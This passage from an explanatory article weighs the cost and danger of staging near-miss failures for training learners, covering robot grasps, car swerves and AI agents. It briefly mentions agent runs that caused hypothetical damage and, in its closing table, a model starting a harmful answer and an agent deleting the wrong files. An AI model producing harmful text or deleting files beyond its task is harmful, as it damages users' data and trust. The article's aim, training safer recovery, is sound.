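The tabletop assumptions imply 51 accepted recoveries an hour, close to the 49 that Ge and colleagues measured. The swerve costs about 17 times as much. Most of the cost on the public road is expected damage, although almost every attempt would end safely.

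The closed course costs slightly more in this example, but it is still the better choice because the developer pays for the track, whereas other road users bear much of the danger of a public swerve without having agreed to it. Combining the expense and the danger into one total hides this difference.

The accident rate is also the number developers know least about. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 swerves without an accident. At three minutes each, these would take 15,000 hours, and no one would collect that many just to check that the method was safe.

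The chance of an accident also depends on how often the demonstrator fails. Suppose drivers failed to recover as often as the FailPoint-X operator, in 11.2 percent of attempts, and one such failure in 1,000 caused a crash. About one attempt in 9,000 would then end in a crash, and an accepted recovery on the public road would cost about $136. Drivers are probably much more reliable at correcting a gentle swerve, but a success rate that is acceptable for tabletop tasks could still be too low for driving.

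The same reasoning applies to agents. If each of the six runs that Anthropic first reported had caused a hypothetical $1 million of damage, the expected damage would be about $43 per run reviewed. A team that counted only computing time and wages would miss this cost.

### Questions that decide the method

The formula gives the cost of a recording but not its value. If the learner would never reach the staged state, even a recovery that costs 94 cents is a waste. If only half of the staged failures resemble the learner's own, each useful recording costs twice as much. Developers should therefore ask whether the learner would reach a state before staging it. The best way to find out is to run an early version of the policy, provided it can fail safely. Otherwise, they must rely on experience with similar systems or on a simulator.

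People who stage a near-miss also need to know whether the demonstrator can reliably recover from it. A few trial attempts in a safe setting will usually show this. If the demonstrator often fails, an easier starting point may help, or a planner may find a way out that a person can't. If nobody can recover, the situation is no longer a near-miss, and the learner must learn to stop earlier.

Where to record a recovery depends largely on what happens if it fails. If the operator can try again, staging the near-miss on the real machine is reasonable. If someone could get hurt, low average harm is not a good enough reason to go ahead.

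Finally, developers should ask whether software can reproduce both the failure and the effects of the response. A simulation that looks convincing is still inadequate if its objects move wrongly. The table applies the last three questions to some near-misses that a learner is likely to reach.

| Near-miss | Can the demonstrator recover? | If recovery fails | Can software reproduce it? | Reasonable choice |
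|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper just misses a cube | Almost always | Try again | Fairly well | Stage it on the robot |
| Plug catches on the edge of its socket | Usually | A damaged plug | Poorly, because contact is hard to model | Noise or takeovers, with spare parts |
| Car drifts within its lane at speed | Usually | A possible crash | Well, if images contain no misleading traces | Edited recordings or a simulator |
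| Car approaches deep floodwater | Only by stopping in time | Loss of the car, possible injury | Appearance better than water depth and force | Simulated practice in stopping, then tests on a closed course |
| Model begins a harmful answer | Yes, by changing course | More harmful text | Exactly | Prefill, with the harmful words masked |
| Agent deletes the wrong files | Yes, if a backup exists | Lost data | Exactly, in a copied system | An isolated sandbox with a safe way to stop |

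The best method can change as the learner improves. A policy that no longer misses the cube doesn't need more recordings of missed grasps, but its remaining failures may be rarer and more dangerous to stage. Developers who began by staging failures at a table may then do better to wait for failures to occur naturally or restore them in a simulator.
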